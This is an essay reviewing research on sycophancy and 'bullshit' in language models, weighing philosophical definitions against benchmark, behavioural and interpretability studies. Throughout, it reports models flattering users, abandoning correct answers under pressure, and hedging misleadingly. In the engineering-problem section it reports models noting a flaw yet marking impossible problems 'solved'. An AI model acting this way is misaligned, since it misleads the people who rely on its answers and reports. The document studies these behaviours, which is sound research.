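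Liang and colleagues interpret the weasel words as a strategy for avoiding commitment on divisive subjects. Some may be, but people do disagree about political opinions, and an answer that says so is accurate. The judge's instructions list "some", "many", "might" and "experts believe" as signs of weasel words. By that standard, "most historians reject this theory" could count against a model, even though it is a good answer to a conspiracy theorist.

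In another exchange from the shop, a customer asked which of three televisions had HDR, a feature that improves contrast. The product list didn't specify it for any of them. Before the training, the assistant said that it had no information, speculated a little, and recommended one while warning that it wasn't certain. Afterwards it said that two of the televisions were "likely" to have HDR. Both replies are full of qualifiers, but the earlier one made clear how little the assistant knew, while the later one implied that it had reason to think two of them had HDR, which it didn't. Counting qualifiers can't distinguish the two replies. That requires checking whether the hedging matches what the assistant knew, as in DeVilling's comparison of a model's confidence with its wording, so the measurement again depends on the model's beliefs.

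### Whether people agree with the judge

To check the AI judge, Liang and colleagues recruited 1,200 people to rate replies to 30 scenarios from BullshitEval. Ten people decided whether each reply contained a given fault. The raters barely agreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was between 0.03 and 0.18.

This is less serious than it sounds, because a group's combined rating can be reliable even when individual raters aren't. A standard formula gives the reliability of the average of k ratings as kα / (1 + (k − 1)α). The second column below applies it to the ten raters, but the results are only a rough guide because the study used majority votes instead of averages. The last column shows the match expected by chance, calculated from the published agreement scores.

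| Fault | Alpha | Reliability of ten raters | Judge matched the majority | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | 0.18 | 0.69 | 70% | 49% |
| Paltering | 0.11 | 0.55 | 70% | 51% |
| Weasel words | 0.03 | 0.24 | 83% | 79% |
| Unverified claims | 0.18 | 0.69 | 90% | 51% |

The judge did well on unverified claims. For weasel words, its 83% agreement with the majority is hardly better than chance, because the judge and the majority each gave one answer for most replies. That imbalance also tends to lower alpha, but there is still very little evidence that anyone can identify weasel words reliably, even though they should be the easiest fault to see in the text alone.

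The raters had a different problem with paltering. They saw only the user's questions and the assistant's replies, so they could not tell that the assistant had left out bad news unless one of its replies mentioned it.

Liang and colleagues put more weight on two perfect scores. When at least 80% of the raters agreed, the judge's verdict always matched theirs. But those are the easy cases, and with 30 scenarios per fault there can't have been many of them. In a second study, 300 people read the judge's verdicts and reasoning before saying whether they agreed, and the majority agreed every time. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that seeing the reasoning probably influenced them. The second study shows that the judge's explanations are convincing, but this is weak evidence that its verdicts are right, because bullshit can be convincing too.

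### A meter for style

An earlier attempt, *The BS-meter* (Trevisan, Giddens and colleagues, 2024), did not use a list of faults. The researchers collected 1,000 articles from *Nature* and asked ChatGPT to write an article to go with each title. ChatGPT had no data to report, so it made some up. The researchers intended this, because Frankfurt thought people bullshit when they have to talk without knowing what they are talking about. The researchers then trained two classifiers, one using the frequency of words and the other using the contexts in which words appear, and both told the real articles from the imitations perfectly.

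They combined the two into a score from 0 (like *Nature*) to 100 (like ChatGPT) and applied it to text by people. Manifestos from British general elections averaged 49.4, and transcripts of everyday British speech averaged 9.4. In a second experiment they used the anthropologist David Graeber's idea of "bullshit jobs", which even the people who do them can't justify. Texts associated with such jobs, including corporate mission statements and biographies of chief executives, averaged 52.5, against 28.9 for texts from jobs such as farming and road maintenance. (The averages printed for the five types of job would give overall figures of about 46 and 26 instead, so at least one of them is probably wrong.)

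Trevisan and colleagues conclude that "politicians talk like ChatGPT". But the manifestos score 50 on their scale, which means they are as similar to *Nature* as to ChatGPT's imitations. The two training sets also differ in much more than honesty. One consists of edited articles by scientists and the other of unedited text by a single chatbot, so the classifiers may have learned to recognise ChatGPT's style. Researchers could test this by giving ChatGPT the real data from each study and asking it to write an accurate report. If those reports also scored near 100, the scale would be measuring style. Elsewhere, Trevisan and colleagues are more careful and say only that the method reliably captures "some property of language".

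### Questions that make no sense

Several newer tests put the nonsense in the question. For BullshitBench, Peter Gostev of the model-ranking company Arena wrote 100 meaningless questions that use real terminology from fields such as law, medicine and finance. Three language models grade each answer on whether it clearly rejects the question, partly challenges it or goes along with it. The share of clear rejections ran from 2% for GPT-4o-mini to 91% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with GPT-5.4 at 48%. Arena also found that models often did worse when allowed to reason for longer. All three companies whose models do the grading have released newer models since the test.

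A model may notice nonsense and still go along with it. In one example from *BullshitBench v2*, an independent reanalysis, Gemini 2.0 Flash was asked about the "fiduciary intensity" of a board resolution. It wrote that this was not a standard legal term, but then defined it and built a scoring system around it. All three judges gave the answer the lowest mark. About 6% of the lowest-scoring answers contained an explicit remark like this. Giving those answers partial credit would barely change the gap between companies, so failure to notice the problem, or at least to mention it, still seems to account for most of the low scores. The reanalysis also found that reasoning tended to lengthen answers from models other than Claude, and that longer answers tended to score lower, perhaps because objections are harder to spot in them. Arena's finding about reasoning may therefore be partly a result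 of the scoring.

Asking about the same nonsense in two ways gives a better idea of how well a model detects it. For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) made up over 62,000 terms and names by recombining parts of real ones, and kept only those that didn't appear in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. When they asked six small open models whether such a thing existed, the models failed to express doubt 16% of the time. When they asked what it meant, the figure was 33%. The gap was wider for Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, which went wrong on 6% of invented terms when asked if they existed and 42% when asked what they meant.

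These models could often tell that a term was suspicious, but whether they said so depended on how the question was worded. That looks like Frankfurt's bullshitter, who can talk about anything. But part of this difference could have more innocent explanations. A question like "Does this term actually exist?" suggests that it might not. Some of the invented terms also have an obvious meaning. Anyone who knows that levamisole is a drug could guess what "levamisole dermatitis" would be, and a model that gave this sensible reading without comment would count as hallucinating.

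Engineering problems avoid this trouble because a program can check whether they have a solution. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. One problem in each pair was solvable, and the other had a single detail changed that made it impossible. The models had to finish by reporting "solved" or "cannot solve", and nobody warned them that a problem might be faulty. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 rejected all 30 impossible problems. But a model could be better at solving mechanics problems and still reject fewer impossible ones. On a separate set of 25 solvable problems, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19 and GPT-5.5 solved 16, yet Opus 4.8 rejected only 7 of the impossible problems, while GPT-5.5 rejected 28.

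Three other recent Claude models together failed 12 times to reject an impossible problem. According to AI raters, the model pointed out the flaw in all 12 replies, and in 11 it solved a corrected problem but reported the original one as solved. In one problem, for example, a gauge showed the end of a beam moving down when the other figures implied it must lift. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote that the reading was inconsistent, ignored it, worked out the lift and answered "solved". A program that read only the status would miss the faulty gauge, though an engineer who read the whole reply would learn about it.

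The wording of the form also mattered. When Yang and Wang retested four models with "flawed" in place of "cannot solve" and asked them to explain the defect, three of the four rejected significantly more impossible problems, but three also solved fewer valid ones.

Opus 4.8's mistakes are harder to excuse. It stated the flaw in eight of the impossible problems that it failed to reject. In five of those, it then ignored the flaw and gave figures for the impossible situation, such as the forces left in a beam under a load that would already have made it collapse.

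## Whether sycophantic models lack concern for truth or let approval outweigh it

Suppose an engineer writes that a beam must already have collapsed, then calculates the forces in it anyway. This engineer would be hard to describe in Frankfurt's terms. "Indifferent" seems wrong because the engineer noticed the truth, but the truth made no difference to the figures. Flatterers are often in a similar position. For example, Nadia's colleague shows her a proof he is proud of. She sees that it fails and would quite like to tell him, but she wants to please him more, so she says it works.

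### Lying, bullshitting or both

By the traditional definition Nadia is lying, but it is less clear whether she is also bullshitting. Frankfurt originally treated lying and bullshitting as separate, but he later accepted that they overlap, as Stokke and Fallis point out in *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars* (2025). In his reply to Cohen, Frankfurt wrote that advertisers generally decide what to say without caring what the truth is. Some also happen to know that what they say is false, so they are both lying and bullshitting.

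The philosopher Thomas Carson challenged Frankfurt's view in 2016 with examples of bullshitters who do care about the truth. Cova (2024) repeats one of them in *What's Wrong with Bullshit*. An interviewer asks a politician who opposes abortion whether she would nominate Supreme Court judges who support the right to it. She talks about the Founding Fathers and outstanding legal minds, takes care to say nothing false, and never answers. A chatbot that judges a user to be in the wrong but leaves this out of its reply does much the same.

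In 2017 Stokke and Fallis tried to accommodate such cases by defining bullshit in terms of questions. On their definition, people bullshit when they answer a question without caring whether their evidence suggests the answer is true or false. The politician meets this definition, but Nadia doesn't, because she wants her colleague to accept a particular answer that she knows is false.

In their 2025 article, Stokke and Fallis tentatively explore a different test. Someone who would say the same thing for the same reasons whether or not they believed it is not guided by the truth, and so is bullshitting. They compare two liars. Jerry wants to stay at home and watch television, so he turns down a dinner invitation by saying that he is eating with his mother. If he really had been eating with her, he would have said so because it was true, so he is only lying. Louise sells a man an umbrella by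 telling him that it is always raining in Chicago at that time of year, though she believes the opposite. She would have said this to sell the umbrella whatever she believed, so she is both lying and bullshitting. Stokke and Fallis acknowledge that a critic could ask why Louise, if she had believed her claim, wouldn't have made it because it was true.

On this test, whether Nadia is a bullshitter depends on why she would have praised a sound proof. If she would have praised it only to please her colleague, she is a bullshitter like Louise. If its soundness would have been part of her reason, she is like Jerry, who is not a bullshitter. Nadia cares a little about the truth, so she is probably like Jerry. All these accounts make her a liar in either case. The test is hard to apply to chatbots, because when truth and flattery agree, a chatbot gives the same answer whatever its reason.

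The charge of bullshit is easier to support under a definition that Cova takes from Johnson (2010). It covers anyone who, without a good excuse, lets a competing interest outrank or replace an impartial interest in the truth, provided they don't believe the statement is false. Nadia doesn't meet this definition because she knows the proof fails, but a friend who gave the proof an even chance of being right and called it correct would. Speakers whose concern for truth is outweighed can therefore be bullshitting if they are unsure whether a statement is true, though they would be lying if they were sure it was false.

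Cova also describes a scientist who wants a Nobel Prize more than he wants the truth. He knows that only true theories will win it, so he checks his evidence carefully. It would be strange to call his theories bullshit. A chatbot could be like this scientist if it is accurate only because accuracy pleases people. The difference between seeking truth and seeking approval would then matter as soon as accuracy stopped pleasing them.

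Definitions of sycophancy leave the question open. In *AI chatbots can prioritize flattery over facts*, an article based on their February 2026 paper, Eisikovits and Turner define it as a tendency to put approval ahead of factual accuracy, moral clarity, logical consistency or common sense. They say the term describes a chatbot's patterns of behaviour, not its character. They don't mention Frankfurt, but their definition fits both a chatbot that gives accuracy no weight and one that ranks it second. Only the first would be a bullshitter on Frankfurt's stricter description.

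Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, come closer to the view that approval outweighs a concern for truth. They trace sycophancy to a conflict between keeping up rapport and telling the truth, which training tends to settle in favour of rapport. But they are proposing a definition, under which a reply is sycophantic if the user has given some cue, the reply moves towards it, and a knowledgeable and honest adviser would have said something materially different. A chatbot with no concern for truth could meet these three conditions just as well.

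### Four hypotheses

An equation makes the alternatives more exact. A claim with probability p has odds of p / (1 − p). The natural logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, is zero for an even chance, positive for anything likelier and negative for anything less likely. Now let

log-odds of affirming the user's claim = t × log(p / (1 − p)) + s

where p is the chatbot's measured belief in the claim, t is the weight it gives to what it takes to be true, and s is the pull of approval. In a neutral question s is zero. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) uses the same kind of scale, on which a user's message adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of each answer.

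| Measured belief in the user's claim | Affirmed with t = 1, s = 0 | Affirmed with t = 1, s = 4 | Affirmed with t = 0, s = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 98% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 86% | 98% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 36% | 98% |

The last two columns are the same for a claim the chatbot is unsure about but differ a good deal for one it firmly disbelieves. So an experimenter who used only hard questions could easily mistake one chatbot for the other.

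At least four hypotheses are worth separating.

| Hypothesis | t in a neutral question | t once the user has stated a view |
|---|---|---|
| Concern is absent everywhere | 0 | 0 |
| Concern is outweighed | positive | unchanged, but s is large |
| Concern is switched off | positive | 0 |
| Truth is only a means to approval | positive, because accuracy pleases | positive only if accuracy would please this user |

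Correct answers to neutral questions rule out only the first hypothesis. If t were zero everywhere, a chatbot would have no basis for choosing an answer when nobody had expressed a view, and it would affirm true and false claims equally often. The other three hypotheses all predict good neutral answers. Sycophancy is usually demonstrated by showing that a model answers correctly when asked alone and wrongly when the user disagrees. This can't show that approval outweighs concern for truth, because the model might have given truth no weight once the user disagreed, or might never have given it weight for its own sake.

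Holding the pressure constant while varying how firmly the model disbelieves the claim can show whether its concern for truth is outweighed or switched off. If the model still gives weight to truth, it should give in less often when it is more confident that the claim is false, whereas if its concern is switched off, its confidence should make no difference. In intermediate cases, the weight on truth, t, falls without reaching zero, as it seems to have done in the shop assistants that Liang and colleagues trained. The pressure, s, also has to be mild enough for the test to work. With s at 10, a model that gives full weight to truth still affirms a claim it believes at 0.01 more than 99% of the time, so it looks as if it gives truth no weight.

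Testing the remaining hypothesis requires varying how much approval the model would gain by being accurate. For example, suppose two users make the same mistaken claim about a piece of code, but one says they will run it in a minute and the other says they never will. If the model corrects only the first, truth may matter to it only when the user is going to find out. This result wouldn't be conclusive, because an honest adviser also has more reason to be careful about code that someone is about to run.

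### Whether surer models give in less

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, measured how sure seven models were before pressuring them. They asked multiple-choice questions up to 100 times each and recorded how much the answers varied. They then gave each model four of the original ten options, let it choose one, suggested another option that was wrong, and asked it to decide between the two. The table shows how often the models switched, averaged over all seven. "Certain" means that repeated questioning always produced the same answer.

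| Subject | Switched when certain | Switched when uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 29.0% | 39.6% |
| Medical treatment | 24.5% | 35.1% |
| Economics | 10.1% | 37.6% |
| Business | 16.2% | 29.9% |

Models switched more often when uncertain in 27 of the 28 combinations of model and subject, though the size of the difference varied widely. The switch rate rose with uncertainty from 7.0% to 77.2% for Llama 3.3 70B on economics, but only from 16.6% to 18.1% for GPT-5.4 on diagnosis. So in most of these cases, what the model took to be true still had some influence after somebody suggested otherwise.

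Guo and colleagues instead call switching under certainty "pure sycophancy" and attribute the extra switching under uncertainty to a separate cause, arguing that sycophancy alone would not depend on how sure the model was. But a constant pull of approval does produce that pattern, because a weaker belief is easier to outweigh. In the example with t at 1 and s at 4, affirmations rise from 36% to 98% as belief in the claim rises from 0.01 to 0.5, although the pull stays the same.

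Some of the switching under certainty may not be sycophancy either. If the model's favourite among the ten options was wrong, it might be missing from the four and then be suggested, in which case switching to it is sincere. With randomly chosen options, this happens for about one in nine of the questions on which the favourite was wrong. In another version, the researchers always suggested the wrong option that the model had chosen most often, so it happens for all of those questions. This may be part of the reason switching under certainty was more common in that version.

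Huang and Zhang (2026) ran a larger and better controlled experiment in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*. They replayed conversations consisting of a question, an answer and one line of pushback, and compared each with the same conversation without the pushback. They did this about 760,000 times with eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In one set of questions, the models gave verdicts on 240 short moral stories. There are no agreed right answers to these questions, but the verdicts can still show whether a model's own view affects what it says.

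The researchers first asked each model for its verdict on each story 21 times without pressure, then had a user express the opposite opinion fairly confidently. Averaged over ten of the models, the user's opinion raised the rate of verdict changes by 39.7 percentage points more on stories where the model had been divided than on stories where it had given the same verdict all 21 times. This is strong evidence against the view that a user's opinion generally switches off the influence of the model's own. If it did, the final verdicts would be equally likely to change on both kinds of story, and the increase would if anything be smaller where the model had been divided, because those verdicts were less stable to begin with.

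For Claude Sonnet 5, the increases were 91.7 points on the divided stories and 17.5 on the unanimous ones. The equation gives similar figures, 92% and 17%, with t at 1 and s at 3, if the model gave the user's verdict a probability of about 0.35 in the first group and 0.01 in the second. So the model's own view may have kept its full weight. But the fit is loose, because there were only ten divided stories and 21 identical verdicts are compatible with any probability of up to about 13% for the opposite verdict.

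Opinions could sway the models even when they had been sure. The models had been unanimous on most of the stories, and these stories contributed about half of the total effect in the three models that opinions swayed most. A user who sees a chatbot back down therefore can't infer that it had been in doubt. Claude Opus 5, however, hardly moved on any of the stories, whether it had been divided or not.

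*Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) reports a much weaker link between a model's confidence in an answer and whether it changes that answer under pressure. Given one answer that changed and one that didn't, confidence before the pressure predicted which had changed only about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the prompt contained a wrong answer not attributed to anyone, models changed 52 to 70% of even those answers to which they had given a probability above 0.99.

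At first sight this favours the view that concern for truth is switched off, but the pressure could also be so strong that differences in belief hardly show. In one of the experiments, a wrong answer repeated once in the prompt with no speaker moved the model 91.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% for a single named speaker. Approval alone can't explain the pull when nobody is speaking. The s in the equation evidently includes a tendency to go along with whatever text is present, which may account for some of what researchers report as sycophancy.

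### Stronger and weaker pressure

If sycophantic models let approval outweigh truth, they should give in more when the user is more insistent or upset. There is surprisingly little evidence that they do.

Models change their answers more often when the user names a wrong answer than when the user only expresses doubt. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), "Are you sure?" changed 4 to 11% of answers, and an explicit false claim changed 15 to 34%. But once the user has named an answer, pressing harder seems to add little. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) found that models adopted the user's position 15.0% of the time when the user just repeated it, and slightly less often when the user tried emotional appeals or fallacious arguments. The type of task explained far more of the variation than the choice of model did, and the user's tactics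 explained almost none. In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), simulated students pressed a tutor with three levels of confidence. When they appealed to authority or to feelings, GPT-5.2 gave way about 16 to 19% of the time at every level.

*Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, 2026) compared five kinds of pressure on models that reason about images. The questions were about clock faces, pathology slides, mathematical diagrams and photographs used to test for racial stereotypes. The researchers kept only questions that a model had answered correctly without pressure. A user then suggested a wrong answer. When the suggestion came in the same message as the question, the models adopted it at these rates, averaged over five models.

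| How the user put the wrong answer | Adopted |
|---|---|
| Stated it flatly | 57.9% |
| Claimed authority | 45.1% |
| Said that others agreed | 39.8% |
| Offered it as a belief | 30.2% |
| Stressed how confident they were | 24.0% |

The flat statement, which contains the least about the user, had the largest effect. When Islam and colleagues reworded the messages, flat statements still ranked first and claims of authority second, but the order of the other three was less reliable. The approval explanation could account for this if naming an answer is enough to show what would please the user, so that insisting adds nothing. But a flat statement also reads most like information, and a model that took it as information would behave in the same way.

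The tendency to agree with users isn't a fixed trait of each model either. Huang and Zhang compared users who asserted the opposite verdict with users who only challenged the model's own. Ranking ten models by their response to each kind of message produced almost unrelated orders (the average correlation was −0.01). GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38.1 points more often after a fairly confident opinion but only 4.7 points more often after a mild challenge. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the challenge had the larger effect, 21.7 points against 13.1. Each story has only two possible verdicts, so a user who doubts one is in effect suggesting the other, and a model that simply tended to agree should respond similarly to both kinds of message. The two rankings were more alike when the models had to answer yes or no, partly because pressure pushed the models towards "no" however the question was phrased.

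Researchers have paid less attention to whether the user could find out the truth. Huang and Zhang compare their method with 14 earlier ones on nine features, such as the number of wordings and whether the test has right answers, but the user's ability to find out the truth isn't one of them. The hypothesis that truth is only a means to approval has therefore been tested much less than the others.

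### Pleasing users or believing them

People often know things that a chatbot doesn't, so it would be a mistake for it to ignore what they say. Bayes' rule, the standard account of how evidence should change a belief, gives

log-odds after hearing the claim = log(p / (1 − p)) + log L

where L is how many times likelier the user is to make the claim if it is true than if it is false. This has the same form as the earlier equation with t at 1. The evidence simply takes the place of approval, so a model's answers can follow the same curve whether it is flattering the user or learning from them.

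The size of the shift can help separate the two. A user who is right 80% of the time about yes-or-no questions, whichever answer is true, has an L of 4, and log L is about 1.4. A model that had given the user's claim a probability of 0.1 should then raise it to about 0.31. With s at 4, it would affirm the claim 86% of the time, which would be reasonable only if L were about 55, meaning that the user was right more than 98% of the time. Shapira and colleagues describe factual sycophancy as updating towards the user's belief by more than that belief justifies as evidence. They use Bayes' rule only as an ideal, since nobody knows how reliable a user is in most real conversations.

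*BASIL* (2025) turns this idea into two measurements, neither of which requires knowing the right answer. One estimates sycophancy after allowing for a rational response to what the user has said. The other estimates how far sycophancy moves the model away from consistent Bayesian updating. Training models to update consistently reduced both sycophancy and departures from Bayes' rule, which is encouraging because training a model to resist users can also make it ignore good corrections. But the result doesn't settle why the model had been overreacting, since someone can be gullible without wanting to please anybody.

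Varying the user's expertise should help here, because an expert's opinion is better evidence than a beginner's. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that the expertise users claimed had a negligible effect, and that stating an opinion accounted for most of the sycophancy. According to *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), the same research found that models were more sycophantic towards first-person opinions ("I believe") than towards third-person ones. A professor's opinion is about equally good evidence whether the professor is the user or somebody the user mentions, but only the user can approve of the model's answer. Together, these results fit the explanation that models seek approval better than the explanation that they learn from the user's opinion.

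*A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) disputes the finding about expertise and criticises an experiment in which labels such as "beginner" and "advanced" changed sycophancy rates by no more than 4.4%. The experiment matched labels and questions at random, so a novice in statistics might be answering a question about quantum computing. It also relied on users' descriptions of themselves, which could be false. The newer study used recognised social roles in the relevant field and found that greater authority increased agreement in clear steps.

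Guo and colleagues also compared the effects of a neutral suggestion, a user's own opinion, and a report that the attending physician or a panel of senior economists had chosen the answer. Models tended to yield most to the experts. Since these experts were not the users, the models seem more likely to have treated them as a source than to have tried to please them. The models may have trusted them far too much, though, because the suggested answer was always wrong and the models were often fully confident in their own answers.

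### When the reasoning gives way too

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, which offers another way to look for a concern for truth that approval outweighs. A model might work out the right answer in its reasoning and then give the user the wrong one, much like Nadia with the proof.

This is rare. Islam and colleagues used language models to judge separately whether the reasoning and the final answer had given way to the user. Three of the researchers also labelled 200 examples, and the models agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another. The reasoning and the answer almost always matched, so when a model gave the user's wrong answer, its reasoning had usually given way too. On average, the rates for reasoning and for answers differed by 1.4 percentage points when the pressure came with the question and by 0.8 when it came afterwards.

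So, at least on these tasks, models mostly don't write down the truth and then suppress it. This doesn't show that truth had no influence on their answers. The user's claim may have persuaded the model, or a tendency to agree may have biased its reasoning, much as people argue themselves into convenient conclusions. The written reasoning would look similar in both cases.

The researchers then took questions on which a model had given in to all five kinds of pressure and replaced its reasoning with the correct reasoning it had produced without pressure, leaving the user's claim in place. On the mathematics problems, 79.2% of the wrong answers became right. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.2 recovered almost every time and GPT-5.4 mini about half the time. The user was still asking for the wrong answer, so pressure hadn't stopped these models from using correct reasoning when it was supplied.

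On the pathology slides, the same treatment corrected only 31.4% of the answers. Islam and colleagues suggest that these answers depend less on a chain of steps, so restoring the steps does less. Another possible reason is that the pathology questions were all yes-or-no, so a model that was only guessing would get half of them right. The researchers selected questions the model had answered correctly but didn't measure how sure it was, so correct guesses would have been included. Restoring the reasoning behind a guess would give the model little reason to resist the user.

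Restored reasoning might also work simply because models tend to continue in line with the preceding text. Huang and Zhang tested something close to this with arithmetic problems in which a model follows two counters through many rounds of a program. They replaced Claude Sonnet 4.6's earlier answer with their own text. When that text was a full, correct derivation, pressure raised the rate at which the model abandoned the right answer by only 4 to 6 percentage points, compared with 17 to 32 points when the text gave just the result. But a faulty derivation also made the model more likely to keep the resulting wrong answer when the user merely challenged it. Truth still made some difference, since under two kinds of challenge the model corrected the faulty derivation in 57% and 38% of its replies and abandoned the sound one in only 6% and 4%. The protection for sound derivations was less clear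 on new problems.

When pressed on its own answers to these problems, Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation. The share of its replies with visible working rose from 15% without pressure to between 70 and 91% under four of the six polite kinds of pushback, and most of the recalculated answers were right. When the user expressed a fairly confident opinion, the model gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51.1 points. A simple count of changed answers would make it look sycophantic, even though the pressure made it more accurate.

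Claude Haiku 4.5 did the reverse. It gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones, by 16.5 points, and when its reply to the same opinion contained no working, it changed its answer 98% of the time. This is close to what one would expect if concern for truth were absent. Yet on the moral stories, Haiku 4.5 had been more likely to keep the verdicts it was sure of, so the same model can fit different hypotheses on different tasks. Huang and Zhang could also see only what the model wrote, and it may have registered that its first answer was right even when it showed no working.

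## Evidence from inside the models

If a model registers a truth that it doesn't write down, the numbers it computes while producing its answer should contain some trace of that truth. Researchers can inspect and change those numbers in open models, whose weights anyone can download. Most of the models they have studied this way are small, and none is among today's most capable, so the results may not apply to the chatbots most people use.

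### Reading activity and changing it

A language model processes text in a series of layers (32 in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B). For each token, it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream (4,096 numbers in that model), and every layer adds to the values in this list. Some of these additions come from attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into probabilities for the next token.

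A probe is a simple classifier that tries to read something from this list, such as whether a statement is true. If h is the list at some layer after the model has processed the statement, the probe computes

P(the statement is false) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where w holds one weight for each number in h, and w·h multiplies the pairs and adds up the results. Researchers fit w and b to statements they know to be true or false, then test the probe on new ones. They often report the AUROC, which is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen false statement a higher score than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. A related tool, the logit lens, converts the list at an intermediate layer into token probabilities as if that layer were the last, which gives a rough idea of the answer the model would produce if it stopped there.

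A successful probe shows that information is present, but the rest of the model may not use it. To find out whether it does, researchers have to intervene. They can copy activations from one run into another (activation patching), silence an attention head or remove a direction from the activations (ablation), or add a direction to them (steering). If the answer changes, the altered activations can affect it. Steering is the weakest evidence of what normally happens, because a large enough addition can put a model into a state it would never reach by itself.

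Researchers can sometimes detect a behavior in a model's internal activity without being able to change it there. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) found that probes could detect sycophancy in several kinds of internal activity, but that steering worked only in a few attention heads in the middle layers. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports finding no single direction that could be used for steering.

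### Where a user's opinion takes effect

*When Truth Is Overridden* used the logit lens to find where in a model a user's opinion displaces the right answer. It tested seven open models, each with roughly seven billion weights, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic subjects. When the user named a wrong answer, the models chose it 63.7% of the time on average. Inside Llama-3.1-8B, neither the right answer nor the user's stood out in the first ten layers. Between layers 16 and 19, the user's answer pulled ahead if the user had expressed an opinion; otherwise the right answer did.

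In these runs, the right answer never became a strong favourite at any layer once the user had given an opinion. The word "overridden" can therefore mislead, because it suggests that the model settles on the truth and then abandons it. Nadia, by contrast, saw the flaw before she praised the proof. The truth may still have had an influence that the logit lens missed, because the lens detects only information that is already in a form ready for output.

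The researchers also patched activity between runs with and without a user's opinion. Putting activity from the runs without an opinion into the runs with one cut Llama's agreement with the user by 36%, and the reverse swap raised agreement to 47%. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because they made the swap at layer 32, the last layer, where replacing the activity is close to replacing the answer.

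In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) patched each layer in turn and used a much stricter test of whether the model knew the answer. They kept a question only if the model answered it correctly when no opinion was present, still chose the right answer when they moved it to a different letter, and switched to a wrong answer when the user stated one. In Llama-3.1-8B, patching began to restore the right answer at about layer 12, several layers before the logit lens could detect any answer. So the user's opinion had entered the model's computation before the model retrieved an answer.

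A few early attention heads carried the user's opinion. Silencing them removed most of the sycophantic agreement and barely affected accuracy on plain questions. Mostly the same heads mattered when the user described hydrogen as the lightest and most abundant element without naming it, so the heads weren't just copying a word or a letter. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the signal was spread over more heads.

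Silencing these heads has much the same effect as deleting the user's opinion from the prompt, and Chen and colleagues had selected questions that the model answers correctly when no opinion is given. The model would therefore return to the right answers whether its concern for truth is outweighed or switches off whenever a user states a view.

The later heads, which retrieve the answer, look more like a switch. They encoded the right answer on plain questions and the user's answer when the user gave an opinion. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) tested four families of models with passages arguing for a wrong answer and found similar heads. In Llama 3, the most important head copies whichever of the four options it attends to. When persuasion succeeded, its output moved all the way from the right option to the wrong one. Sun and colleagues conclude that persuasion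 doesn't work by gradually eroding confidence.

However, this head's output would jump just as suddenly if earlier layers weighed the truth against the persuasive passage and the head only passed on the result. The passages also involved no user to please. Sun and colleagues found the same mechanism when a web page contained an instruction to favour that page over others, so some of the mechanism behind sycophancy is probably a general one for following text.

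Users who only express doubt have a different effect. When the user asked "Are you sure?" without naming an answer, only four of the ten most important early heads were the same as before. Several of the new ones encoded the right answer, and Chen and colleagues infer that they suppress it. The model would then be sensitive to truth in a strange way, using the right answer to determine what to avoid. But the right answer was also the model's first answer, so these heads may only encode what it said earlier. Repeating the experiment with wrong first answers would distinguish between these explanations.

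### One kind of sycophancy or several

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, compared agreement with false claims, agreement with true claims, and praise. Their main experiments used simple sums and facts that the model answered correctly when asked neutrally. For each behaviour they computed a direction,

w = (average h with the behaviour) − (average h without it)

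and compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, agreeing with a true claim and agreeing with a false one had almost the same direction (0.99). By layer 25 the two were nearly unrelated (0.07). Praise stayed separate from both throughout.

Qwen3-30B's activity differed between replies that agreed with a true claim and replies that agreed with a false one. The text "Yes, you're right" is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from information about the claim. But the model almost never agreed with a false sum on its own, so the researchers must have supplied most of the sycophantic replies it processed. Its activity may not show the same difference when the model produces the false agreement itself.

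Steering along the false-agreement direction raised false agreement by 16.6 percentage points on average across the layers, and shifted the other behaviours by only about one point. Vennemeyer and colleagues take this as evidence that the behaviours are separate. But the model already agreed with every true claim, so genuine agreement could not rise, and a general push towards "yes" would have had the same effect on the two kinds of agreement. A harder test, based on popular misconceptions, is more convincing because the model endorsed misinformation in 49.8% of its replies before any steering. In that test, steering along the same direction still affected false agreement 4.5 times as much as it affected genuine agreement.

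In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) asked whether giving way on a fact resembles giving way on an opinion. In their conversations, the assistant first corrects a false claim or stays neutral about a strong opinion, and the user then pushes back. They trained probes to detect whether the model gave in. The table shows each probe's AUROC on both kinds of conversation.

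| Probe trained on | Tested on | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Facts | Opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinions | Opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinions | Facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |

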